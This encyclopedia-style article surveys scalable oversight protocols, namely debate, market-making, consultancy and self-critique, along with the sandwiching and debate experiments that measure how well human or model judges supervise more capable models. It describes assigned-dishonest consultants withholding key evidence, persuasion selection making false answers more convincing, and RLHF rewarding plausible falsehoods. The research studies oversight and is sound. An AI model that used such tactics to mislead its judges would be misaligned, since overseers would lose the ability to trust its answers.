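# Debate and other oversight protocols tested in sandwiching experiments

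## Sandwiching experiments and the protocols they were meant to test

Scalable oversight is the problem of reliably supervising an AI system on tasks where it may outperform its supervisor. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. This works only as far as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Once a model knows more than they do about contract law or surgery, they can also give high ratings to its mistakes and to deliberately misleading answers. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several protocols to deal with this, each a fixed set of rules for how a supervisor and one or more AI systems interact before the supervisor decides. In debate, the best-known protocol, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge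 picks between them. The protocols are still mostly research proposals, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using one in production.

Oversight protocols are awkward to test because the model must know more than its supervisor, who would otherwise not need the protocol, but not more than everyone, since someone has to score the result. A sandwiching experiment therefore uses a model whose ability lies between that of the non-experts who supervise it and that of the experts who score the outcome. Ajeya Cotra proposed the idea in 2021. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), by a team based mainly at the AI company Anthropic, developed it into a research design and reported a small trial.

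### The design

Cotra's example was medical advice. The training data for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, included far more medical research than any one clinician could read. It also included outdated and debunked research and a great deal of uninformed writing from social media, so the model's answer to a question about symptoms might not draw on the reliable material. Cotra asked whether people with no medical training could prompt or train such a model to give only sound advice, without ever asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. They might ask each question in many different ways and accept only answers that stayed the same and came with reasonable evidence. This would catch some errors but miss any that the model made consistently.

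The experiment has three parties. The experts have the skills the task needs and judge in good faith, so their verdict represents the best supervision anyone could give. The model has most of the relevant knowledge but does not reliably apply it. Bowman and colleagues call a model misaligned on a task when it does badly if simply asked, but would do well with modest help, such as fine-tuning or a few worked examples. The non-experts understand the task and want it done well, but lack some knowledge or skill they need to do it or check the model's work. They may use the model however they like, but they may not use the experts or anything the experts have already written.

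Work then proceeds in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try different approaches until they are satisfied that the model performs well. The experts see the result only after that, and compare it with what a model would do under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method based on the experts' assessment and repeat the inner loop with non-experts. The goal is a method that succeeds on the first pass through the inner loop, because no one will be able to run the outer loop for a system that surpasses every expert.

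Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways for their own trial. They kept the model fixed, so participants could talk to it but not inspect it or train it further. They also replaced experts with answer keys, which restricted the trial to multiple-choice questions with known answers. Both changes make an experiment much cheaper. Bowman and colleagues argue that fixing the model is a minor limitation, since people who can reliably get good answers out of a fixed model could later use those answers to train it. Relying on answer keys is a bigger limitation. Researchers can measure how often the non-experts were right, but not how well an expert could have got the same model to perform, and they cannot test open-ended work for which no key exists.

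### The protocols

A sandwiching experiment can test any method for supervising a more capable model. The simplest method is conversation. The supervisor questions the model, asks the same question again in a fresh session to see whether the answer changes, and uses ordinary judgement to evaluate the replies.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. A model gives an answer, then argues for and against it in turn, and a human judge uses the arguments to decide between the two sides. The judge doesn't need to be able to solve the problem, only to tell which side made the stronger case. The protocol therefore depends on true claims being easier to defend to that particular judge than false ones. Researchers can approximate debate by prompting an existing model to take each side, but the full protocol trains the debaters, rewarding each for beating the other.

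Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) adapts debate by replacing the two debaters with a model that predicts and a model that argues. For a yes-or-no question, the predictor states a probability, p₀, that the human judge will answer yes at the end of the process. The arguer writes whatever will shift that probability most, in either direction. The predictor reads the argument and states a new probability, p₁, and the rounds continue until the probability stops changing. The judge then reads all the arguments and gives a final probability. Training rewards the predictor for how close it was to the judge's final probability at each round, and the arguer for the size of the shift it caused, |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|. After training, only the predictor is used.

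The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets. If a trader can profit by producing an argument that moves the price, then once the price stops moving, it should reflect what the judge would believe after hearing every relevant argument. Hubinger also requires the arguer to care only about its next move, because an arguer that planned ahead could release its evidence in small pieces and collect a reward for each.

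In response to Hubinger's market-making proposal, a reader argued that debate can settle harder questions with a transcript of the same length. Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time and the question is the sum of a thousand numbers. In a debate, one side states the total and the totals of the two halves, the other side says which half is wrong, and after about ten steps the dispute narrows to a single addition that the judge can check. In market-making, the judge has no reason to believe a bare claim about half the list, so the arguments would have to go through it number by number. Hubinger amended the procedure to let the arguer ask the predictor other questions and cite its answers. With this change, market-making can match debate on the example if the predictor already gets the smaller sums right. The predictor can learn to do that in arithmetic by starting with the smallest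 sums, but many questions have no such obvious smaller parts.

Bowman and colleagues put self-critique, amplification and recursive reward modelling in one family, because all of them give the supervisor an assistant and then supervise the assistant in the same way. People rate a model's work by an ordinary method such as RLHF, while a second model points out things that should affect the rating. They train this second model by rating its remarks. The members of the family differ in what the assistance consists of:

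- In self-critique, a model comments on the flaws in its own output. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that such critiques help people find faults in summaries and code, though the critics also invent faults. Later experiments take up critique as a cheaper substitute for debate.
- In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, answers it with the help of several copies of the current model, and uses the combined answer to train the next model.
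- Recursive reward modelling concentrates on the scoring. A reward model is a model trained to predict human ratings. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hierarchy of them, in which each takes its supervision from a higher one and human judgement supplies the ultimate standard.

Debate and market-making are especially suitable for sandwiching because they let researchers test a judge against capable, misleading argument today, without building a model that deceives of its own accord. In most experiments the available model is fairly honest, so a supervisor who simply trusts it does well and learns nothing about handling a deceptive one. In debate, a model assigned a wrong answer has to argue for it as convincingly as it can, however honest it normally is.

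### Plain conversation in 2022

Bowman and colleagues tested only the first protocol on their list. Their model was a 52-billion-parameter assistant trained with RLHF to be helpful. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU questions come largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams, and many need specialised knowledge. QuALITY questions are hard questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. A careful reader can answer most of them, so the researchers handicapped participants by allowing only five minutes per question, too little time to read a story, which would take 15 to 30 minutes. Participants could search the text, while the assistant had the whole story in its context.

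The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited ten people, five for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it. The researchers dropped one person from each group, so each human result below is based on four people.

| Condition | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
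| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, pooled vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (earlier published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The best prompting method had the model reason step by step twenty times and kept the reasoning that a separate model scored highest. People using the assistant beat this method by about ten percentage points on both tasks but fell well short of estimated expert performance, which for QuALITY comes from people without a time limit.

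According to their notes, participants working on MMLU came to trust the assistant on single facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked whether each answer choice was true or false, and reset the conversation between choices so that the assistant could not fit its later answers to an earlier mistake. On QuALITY, they asked the assistant for a quotation and then looked for it in the story.

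These methods did not always catch the assistant's mistakes. One MMLU question asked which style of leadership produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and his colleagues. A participant asked about two of the options in separate sessions. The assistant rejected both with confident explanations, so the participant chose a third, democratic leadership. The correct answer was authoritarian leadership, one of the two the assistant had rejected. Among the MMLU answers in which the pooled vote reached its maximum confidence of 99%, only 81% were right. Access to the assistant raised individual participants' average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80% but worsened their calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Calibration improved on QuALITY, where participants could check claims against the text.

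The result is weaker because the interface showed participants the correct answer after each question. The researchers wanted participants to learn which questioning strategies worked, and the feedback probably taught them little about the subject matter, since accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves. But a supervisor of a stronger system gets no such feedback, so the experiment left out a large part of the problem, which is deciding without feedback when a method is reliable enough to use.

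The researchers excluded the two best performers of the ten participants. Working alone, these two had scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, above the model's best results. They didn't fit the sandwiching setup because the model had little to offer that they lacked. Excluding them is defensible for that reason, but it removes a large share of the participants, and the ones most likely to show that the assistant brought no benefit.

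### People checking a system that is usually right

The source of the ten-point gain is also in doubt. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the conversations from the 2022 experiment. On MMLU, participants had sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and a replication showed a wider gap, 3.6 against 5.8. If cross-examination had produced the gain, one might expect more messages before correct answers. The pattern fits a simpler strategy, in which people rely on their own knowledge when they know the answer and otherwise accept what the model tells them. A team can beat both of its members that way without anyone detecting an error, but the advantage shrinks as models come to know everything their supervisors know. The evidence is only suggestive, because people also talk longer about questions they find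 hard. On QuALITY, the number of messages made no difference, so this explanation does not account for the larger gain there.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies with questions on law, medicine or surgery, and the artificial language Lojban, subjects that participants would know little about. Every question had two answers to choose from. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always, and the researchers chose the questions so that it was right on exactly three in four. They let the model give its own answer instead of assigning it a side, because a model told to defend a falsehood may do so badly, particularly after training that rewards truthfulness.

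In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, gave a probability for each answer, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. Half first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, which amounts to a single round of debate. Accuracy across both groups rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% that anyone could have reached by copying the model. Those who read both arguments ended at 73% and the others at 69%, but the analysis planned in advance found no significant benefit from the arguments. An exploratory comparison found that the arguments helped when the model was wrong.

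The second study gave people more time and an outside source to check against. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they stated a probability, read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, stated a new probability, and then researched online for about 20 minutes before making a final judgement. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance. The list may have been poor, as experts thought only about 40% of its questions were likely to guide a layperson usefully.

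More troublingly, people in both groups became more confident after searching online, even on questions where GPT-4 had given the wrong answer. This also happened among later participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. People who expect the model to be right, they say, take support for any of its claims as support for its conclusion. Participants did move towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, but neither group did better than it would have by always accepting the model's answer. Ten further people who searched the web without seeing an AI answer also averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main study. With so few people and such a wide spread of scores, this is only weak evidence that seeing the model's answer first may do harm.

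Neither study shows that oversight protocols fail in general. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the AAAI conference version of the study by Recchia and colleagues, restricts the null results to the simple protocols and settings tested. The studies do raise the standard for later protocols, which have to beat both an unaided judge and one who just accepts the answer of a model that is usually right.

### Trials of the other protocols

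Bowman and colleagues ended by calling for trials of debate, market-making and recursive reward modelling. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tested market-making in *From Competition to Coordination*. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points on average for Qwen models and by much less, or not at all, for GPT and Llama models. However, the same model predicted and argued, with no human judge, so this was not a sandwiching experiment. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) came closest to a trial of recursive reward modelling in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, where people judged a model's answers to hard exam questions through layers of the model's own critiques. In mathematics, with the larger of two models, people scored 44% alone, 69% after reading two of its answers, 70% after also reading two critiques and 66% with one more layer, while the model scored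 63% by itself. Most experiments have tested debate, beginning with people who argued over stories the judge had not read. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that the experiments designed for debate do not carry over to other protocols.

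## Debates between people over a story the judge has not read

Two trials of debate were already out when Bowman and colleagues called for such work in November 2022. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) reported the first in April, in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Much the same team reported the second in October, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Samuel Bowman, of New York University and later also Anthropic, co-wrote both of these papers and the November one. Neither trial found that debate helped. A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported that it did, using the same set of stories. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the teams compared debate with different things.

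### Making an expert out of a reader

All these experiments rely on an information gap, which researchers create by letting the debaters read material that the judge can't. Bowman described the idea in a short post about the first trial, *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (2022), in which the debaters' time to read the story substitutes for expertise. The stories come from QuALITY and are mostly science fiction, so general knowledge is little help. Researchers need a steady supply of new stories because a judge who has seen one debate about a story already knows part of it.

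The other unusual choice was to use people instead of models as the debaters. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell had recommended this in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They argued that much of the uncertainty about debate concerns the human judge, and that research on judges should not have to wait for models that can argue well. They suspected that debate would amplify a judge's existing strengths and flaws, so that a careful judge could follow reasoning he or she could not have produced, while a biased one might reward whichever debater played to the bias.

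By 2022 there was also a practical reason to use human debaters. Language models handled long texts badly, and Bowman expected skilled, well-paid writers to give a better idea of whether the approach could work at all. In a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, he said that models had not been reliable enough to make interesting debaters. The people in these experiments therefore stand in for future AI systems that argue as well as a capable human and know something the judge does not.

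### Written arguments in 2022

For the April study, 14 freelance writers read the stories and wrote arguments of at most 500 characters, each with one to three quotations attached. Every question had two possible answers, one right and one wrong but tempting, and the team collected one argument for each. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose their side. The bonus was five times as large for wrong answers, which are harder to defend.

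The judges were 194 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They had 90 seconds per question and could skim or search the whole story. In one condition they had only the story. In a second they also saw the quotations that the writers for both sides had selected, and in a third they saw the quotations and the arguments.

Judges answered 63 to 70% of questions correctly with the story alone, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding quotations raised accuracy to between 72 and 74%. When judges also saw the arguments, accuracy was 68 to 72%, so the arguments didn't help beyond the quotations attached to them. Readers without a time limit get about 90% of these questions right, so the judges had room to improve.

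A survey of 91 of the judges gives some idea of why. Those who said they read the quotations did better than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no difference. Nearly a quarter mistrusted the arguments and ignored them. This is sensible when half the arguments are misleading, but it also means that judges miss whatever the honest argument contains. Lack of time seems a less likely cause, since pilot judges with 120 seconds did little better than those with 60.

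Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the writers worked independently, so neither side pointed out the flaws in the other's case. In the comments on Bowman's post, Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, wrote that he strongly suspected multi-turn debates could handle these questions, and that if they could not, it would be significant evidence about debate or about human reasoning. Beth Barnes, who had run debates on long texts, was less hopeful because readers often sense that a passage implies something without knowing which words gave them that impression, which makes their reading hard to defend with quotes.

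The October study added one round of rebuttal, in which another group of writers attacked the existing arguments, again with quotations. This time the judges were 16 freelancers, the better-performing half of 32 from a pilot. They had up to five minutes for each judgment and judged once after the first arguments and again after the counter-arguments, on a scale whose midpoint meant abstaining. The bonuses initially made it worthwhile to answer at 60% confidence or more.

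Under that simple incentive, judges who had read both rounds of argument answered correctly 72.2% of the time and wrongly 20.7% of the time. Judges who had seen only the quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. The team then changed the bonuses so that judges could expect to gain from answering only if they were at least 75% confident. Judges abstained more, and gave 4.9 right answers for every wrong one whether or not they had seen arguments. None of the differences between seeing and not seeing arguments was statistically significant.

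Poor writing does not explain the result. Parrish and colleagues read four of the stories themselves and rated the arguments and counter-arguments above 7 out of 10 on average. At least 85% of the counter-arguments directly addressed the argument they were meant to rebut. The researchers did notice two kinds of question. Some had a factual answer, so the writer defending the wrong one had to lie or take facts out of context. Others required interpretation, such as judging the mood of the story, and a good writer could make a fair case for either answer. The researchers suspected that these interpretive questions made reading comprehension an especially hard test for debate.

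### Live debates in 2023

Michael and colleagues used the same stories but changed most of the rest of the experiment. Their judges never saw the text. The debates were live written exchanges, and the judge could question both sides for as long as he or she thought it worthwhile. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team; six were members of the research team, three of whom had debated competitively; and one was a master's student with years of training in Jewish legal argument.

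A debate ran as follows:

1. The judge read the question and two answers, and stated a probability for each. This was almost always close to 50%.
2. Two debaters, each assigned one answer, wrote opening statements without seeing the other's.
3. The judge read both statements, commented or asked questions, gave new probabilities and decided whether to stop or continue.
4. If the judge continued, the debaters replied one after the other. The judge saw neither reply until both were in, because dishonest debaters tended to take longer and the delay could have given them away.
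5. Once the judge stopped, the latest probabilities became the final decision, and everyone learned the right answer.

A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted verified quotations in yellow, so a debater could mislead the judge about the meaning of a quoted passage but not its wording. If both debaters used their full quotation allowance, they would reveal about 1.8% of an average story in each round.

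The team scored judges with the formula

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability that the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is 0. A judge who ends at 90% on the right answer after two continuations scores log₂(0.9) − 0.10, or about −0.25. One who declares a coin flip at the start scores exactly −1. A judge who ends with only 10% on the right answer scores below −3, even before the penalty for continuing.

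Under the logarithmic scoring rule, judges get the best expected score by reporting their true confidence. Suppose a judge is 70% sure. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of about −0.88, while reporting 99% gives about −2.0, because the 30% chance of a very low score outweighs the small gain from being right. The penalty for continuing discourages judges from prolonging a debate until the two sides have quoted the entire story, which would eliminate the information gap. Michael and colleagues set the penalty low enough that a judge at 90% should continue for another round even if it would raise confidence only to 92%.

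Each debater's score was log₂ of the probability the judge gave their answer, with no penalty for length. A length penalty would have given debaters who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly. Scores did not affect pay, since participants earned an hourly wage, but they also competed for places on a leaderboard.

### A single adviser who may be lying

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy to find out what the second debater contributed. In consultancy, the judge talks to one adviser, the consultant, who has read the story and argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge knows which answer the consultant is defending but not whether it is correct. The consultant can write and quote twice as much as a debater, so a judge can receive as much material per round as in a debate. Refusing to answer questions is a poor strategy for a dishonest consultant because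 it looks suspicious.

Consultancy is meant as a worst case of RLHF, which rewards plausible but false answers whenever raters cannot tell them from true ones. A model trained this way might mislead people only occasionally, and without being told to. Consultancy makes the deception deliberate and frequent so that an experiment can measure how well judges cope with it. Consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed all of them would be right only half the time. This makes consultancy comparable to debate.

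The team ran both protocols with either people or GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, as debaters or consultants. All the judges were human.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
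| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

Judges were ten percentage points more accurate with human debaters than with human consultants, and they needed about a third less text. Michael and colleagues estimate that accuracy could reach at most about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key. Human debate was the only setting in which judges scored better on average than they would have by immediately assigning 50% to each answer. The penalty for four rounds of consultancy was at most 0.2 points, so most of the loss came from the judges' probabilities. The score is logarithmic, so one confident mistake can cancel the gains from several correct answers.

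The ten-point gap is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04, or p = 0.0487 after allowing for differences between judges). The true gap could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 20 points. The order of data collection may also have favoured debate. Debates began in February 2023 and consultancies only in June, by which time the participants had months of practice at judging debates and little at judging consultants. Another drawback is that some of the participants had designed the study.

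The researchers illustrate how a second debater can help the judge with a question about *The Cool War*, a story in which a Russian spy named Pashkov sells arms to two Cubans. The judge had to decide whether Pashkov wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans or to take the blame for his own scheme. The second answer is correct, but a line of dialogue in which Pashkov welcomes any disturbance near the United States supports the first. In the debate, the honest debater replied that Pashkov later planted the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge's confidence in the right answer rose from 30% to 99% in two rounds. In the consultancy, a dishonest consultant kept returning to the line of dialogue. The judge asked for evidence on the other side and for the opening and closing passages of the story, but never learned about the stolen car. After eleven turns, the judge chose the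 wrong answer with 60% confidence and remarked that evidence might be missing.

### Where the judges went wrong

The researchers labelled each wrong judgment involving human debaters or consultants, about two dozen in each setting, with one or more causes. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater overlooked or wasted important evidence. Judges missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of the failed debates, and in a third they stopped too early, either after a single round or immediately after changing their minds.

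Michael and colleagues take this as a reason to expect debate to improve, and consultancy to get worse, as debaters and consultants become more skilled. Better debaters would overlook less, and a rule requiring one more round after any change of mind would prevent the hasty decisions, but a better consultant would hide evidence more effectively. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because dishonest debaters would become more skilled too. The team concede that their dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that would have beaten an honest opponent.

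The GPT-4 results fit the same prediction, though weakly. Replacing GPT-4 with people raised accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%, but neither change was significant. GPT-4 also differed from the students in more than skill. It was a poor liar, and judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 sometimes gave away the correct answer when judges asked it to summarise the story. The researchers acknowledge that training for helpfulness and honesty may partly explain why it lied poorly. In debates, GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did and often repeated itself.

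Judges were best calibrated in human debates, where their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. But in every setting, judges were overconfident when they were most sure of their answers. When judges of human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. Bowman said in his talk that judges had confidently chosen the wrong answer on 6 or 7% of questions, despite months of practice and discussion. He wanted a protocol whose confident verdicts were reliable, even if it left many questions undecided, and the debates still fell short of that.

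### Why the results differ

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why their debates succeeded where the earlier ones had failed. Their judges could not read the story, whereas a judge who can search the text may pay little attention to the arguments. Judges could also ask about whatever confused them. And since another round was always possible, a debater who lied had to expect a challenge, whereas exchanges in the 2022 studies ended after one rebuttal at most. The debaters in 2023 were also more practised in live argument than the earlier freelancers, who wrote at home. Any of these differences could matter, but the experiments changed them all together, so the results cannot show how much each contributed. The accuracies are not directly comparable either, because a judge with no help scores well over 60% with access to the story and about 50% without it.

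The choice of baseline matters more. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments add anything to evidence that both sides have already selected, while Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposed advisers are better than one who is wrong half the time. Debate can fail the first test and pass the second without contradiction.

The judges in 2022 who saw only quotations already had much of what a debate provides, because advocates for both answers had picked the passages. A consultant picks passages for only one answer. Much of the ten-point gain in 2023 could therefore have come from the second debater's evidence, and the arguing itself may have added little. Half of the failed consultancies were missing a key piece of evidence, which is consistent with this explanation.

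Michael and colleagues prefer a different explanation, in which a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it. They note that consultants quoted more per round than the two debaters combined, yet left judges less accurate. This comparison is not conclusive, because a dishonest consultant can use the whole quotation allowance on passages that support the wrong answer. A direct test, which the 2023 experiment did not include, would show judges the quotations from both debaters without the arguments or the rest of the story.

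The choice of consultancy also limits what the positive result means for practice. Consultancy is a good test of whether judges trust an adviser too much, which is how Recchia and colleagues describe its use, but many real models are right far more than half the time. The evidence also came from a single kind of task, a limit Julian Michael stressed in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Stories suit debate in one important respect, because a short quotation can often settle a dispute. In earlier debates between people about physics problems, Barnes and Christiano had found that a dishonest debater could build an argument so long that neither side could say where the mistake was. Michael and colleagues saw little of this, but their debaters could quote from a text.

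However, debate's advantage over consultancy may not depend on hiding a text from the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had a language model argue about unfamiliar science and technology before human judges. The judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate and did not improve after a consultancy.

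## Debates between language models, and whether rewarding persuasion helps the judge

In full debate training, a debater earns its reward by winning, whichever answer it has to defend. This makes debaters more persuasive without requiring anyone to know the right answers. More persuasive debaters might help the judge by exposing more of each other's mistakes, or they might only be better at making false answers look true. Experiments with human debaters could not settle this because researchers cannot easily vary a person's persuasiveness. Since 2024, several teams have instead varied the persuasiveness of language models and measured how judge accuracy changes as the debaters get better at winning.

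### Why winning might favour the truth

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, based their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater who lies will usually lose to a good opponent, so rewarding wins pushes both sides towards true statements. If it is false, the same reward trains debaters to lie more convincingly. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that could be true for some judges and subjects and false for others.

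Their example is a choice of holiday. One agent recommends Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because it is warmer. The first agent replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped the debate before that answer would have chosen wrongly. The debate should end only when neither side has a reply that would change the judge's mind. It can still be short, because each agent raises only its strongest objection.

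Refutation also needs evidence that a debater cannot fake. Two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues used pixels from images of handwritten digits as evidence that the debaters could not fake. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

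### Model debaters with a story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on the QuALITY stories, where Michael and colleagues had found no benefit from debates between copies of GPT-4. The debaters could read the story and the judge could not. In the main comparison, the debaters were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, and the judge was either a person or another copy of the same model.

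Each debate lasted three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. A consultant could write up to 300 words, so judges read about as much in consultancy as in debate. Software compared every quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified, and judges had instructions to trust only those.

The researchers recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, choosing them by how well they agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. The researchers did not select judges by accuracy, because that would have used the answer key. These judges made 953 decisions on 47 questions.

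| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The figure for people with the story comes from earlier readers of QuALITY. The figure for people alone comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so comparisons with it are rough. Debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy is more reliable, and matches the gap Michael and colleagues found with human debaters.

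The human judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters between rounds or only read a finished transcript. This surprised Khan and colleagues, since questions let a judge direct the debate towards whatever is unclear, and Michael and colleagues had listed questioning among the likely reasons for their own success. When a language model asked the questions, accuracy fell slightly.

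Confident decisions were more reliable. Judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their decisions, and 94% of those decisions were right. People judging these debates tended to be underconfident, whereas the judges in 2023 had been overconfident when they felt most sure. Model judges were overconfident in every protocol.

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts for all 161 wrong decisions by human judges. In 67% of the failed debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 2023 and therefore expected greater skill to help debate and harm consultancy.

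### Selecting for persuasion

Khan and colleagues could test whether persuasion helps the judge because they varied how persuasive the models were without training them. In best-of-N selection, a debater writes N versions of its argument. A second model, which like the judge has not read the story, estimates how likely each version is to persuade a judge, and only the highest-scoring one enters the debate. During scoring, a stock sentence replaces the opponent's argument, which has not been written yet. In critique-and-refinement, a model that has read the story writes several criticisms of a draft, another model picks the most helpful, and the debater revises. Neither method uses the right answer to choose or revise arguments, and best-of-N worked better.

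The researchers measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share of debates equal to

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of their debates. Only differences between ratings matter, so the team set the rating of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 at zero. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection was rated 141, so it should beat plain Claude 2.1 about 69% of the time. Each pair of debaters argued both sides of every question, so neither gained from drawing the easier side.

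Twenty debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection, played a tournament. Debaters won more often when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on a new set of questions. The judge was more accurate when the debater had a higher tournament rating, so selecting debaters only for winning had helped the judge.

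By contrast, judge accuracy fell as selection made consultants more persuasive, because those defending wrong answers improved more than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models already argued well for the truth after RLHF, which left more room to improve at defending falsehoods. Debaters came from the same models and went through the same kind of selection, so having an opponent probably explains why persuasiveness helped judges in debate but hurt them in consultancy.

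The trend held when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the debates. Human judges also did worse with weaker debaters, although two debaters whose ratings differed by 139 points helped them about equally. The ratings came from model judges, and people are evidently persuaded by somewhat different things. Arnesen, Rein and Michael later made two criticisms in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024): the link between skill and accuracy is unclear among the strongest debaters, and the model judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. Consultancy might have looked better with a less gullible judge. Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind also found a weaker link between debater strength and accuracy in 2024, on a wider range of tasks.

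### Quotations, arguments and honesty

Khan and colleagues ran the test that was missing in 2023, showing the judge both sides' quotations without their arguments. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, accuracy was much higher with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and lowest with arguments alone. In this setting, the arguments mostly helped the debater defending the wrong answer. This supports the suspicion that debate helps by bringing out evidence for both answers, and that the arguing contributes little. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find them more natural to read.

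Khan and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on quotations. If debaters did not have to quote the text, one could invent a different story in which its answer was right, and a judge without the text could not find out. They expect useful debates in other fields to need an equivalent, such as experimental data in physics, but much of a strong model's knowledge may have no source that it can cite.

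Their second reservation is that RLHF had given all the models some tendency to be truthful, and they would sometimes concede when assigned a wrong answer. The team reduced this by using the most plausible wrong answer to each question. Still, debaters arguing for the correct answer might have had an advantage partly because their opponents were reluctant to lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models persuade better when they argue for what they already believe. If so, a model that sincerely believes a wrong answer could be a more dangerous debater than one that has to lie.

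Model judges also respond to things unrelated to evidence. GPT-4-Turbo preferred longer arguments, so Khan and colleagues imposed strict word limits. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) found that rhetorical style could sway the judge towards a false answer in single-round debates judged by five open models. Picking the best of sixteen arguments exploits such weaknesses only mildly, but training can exploit them much more because it changes the debater itself.

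### Training debaters to win

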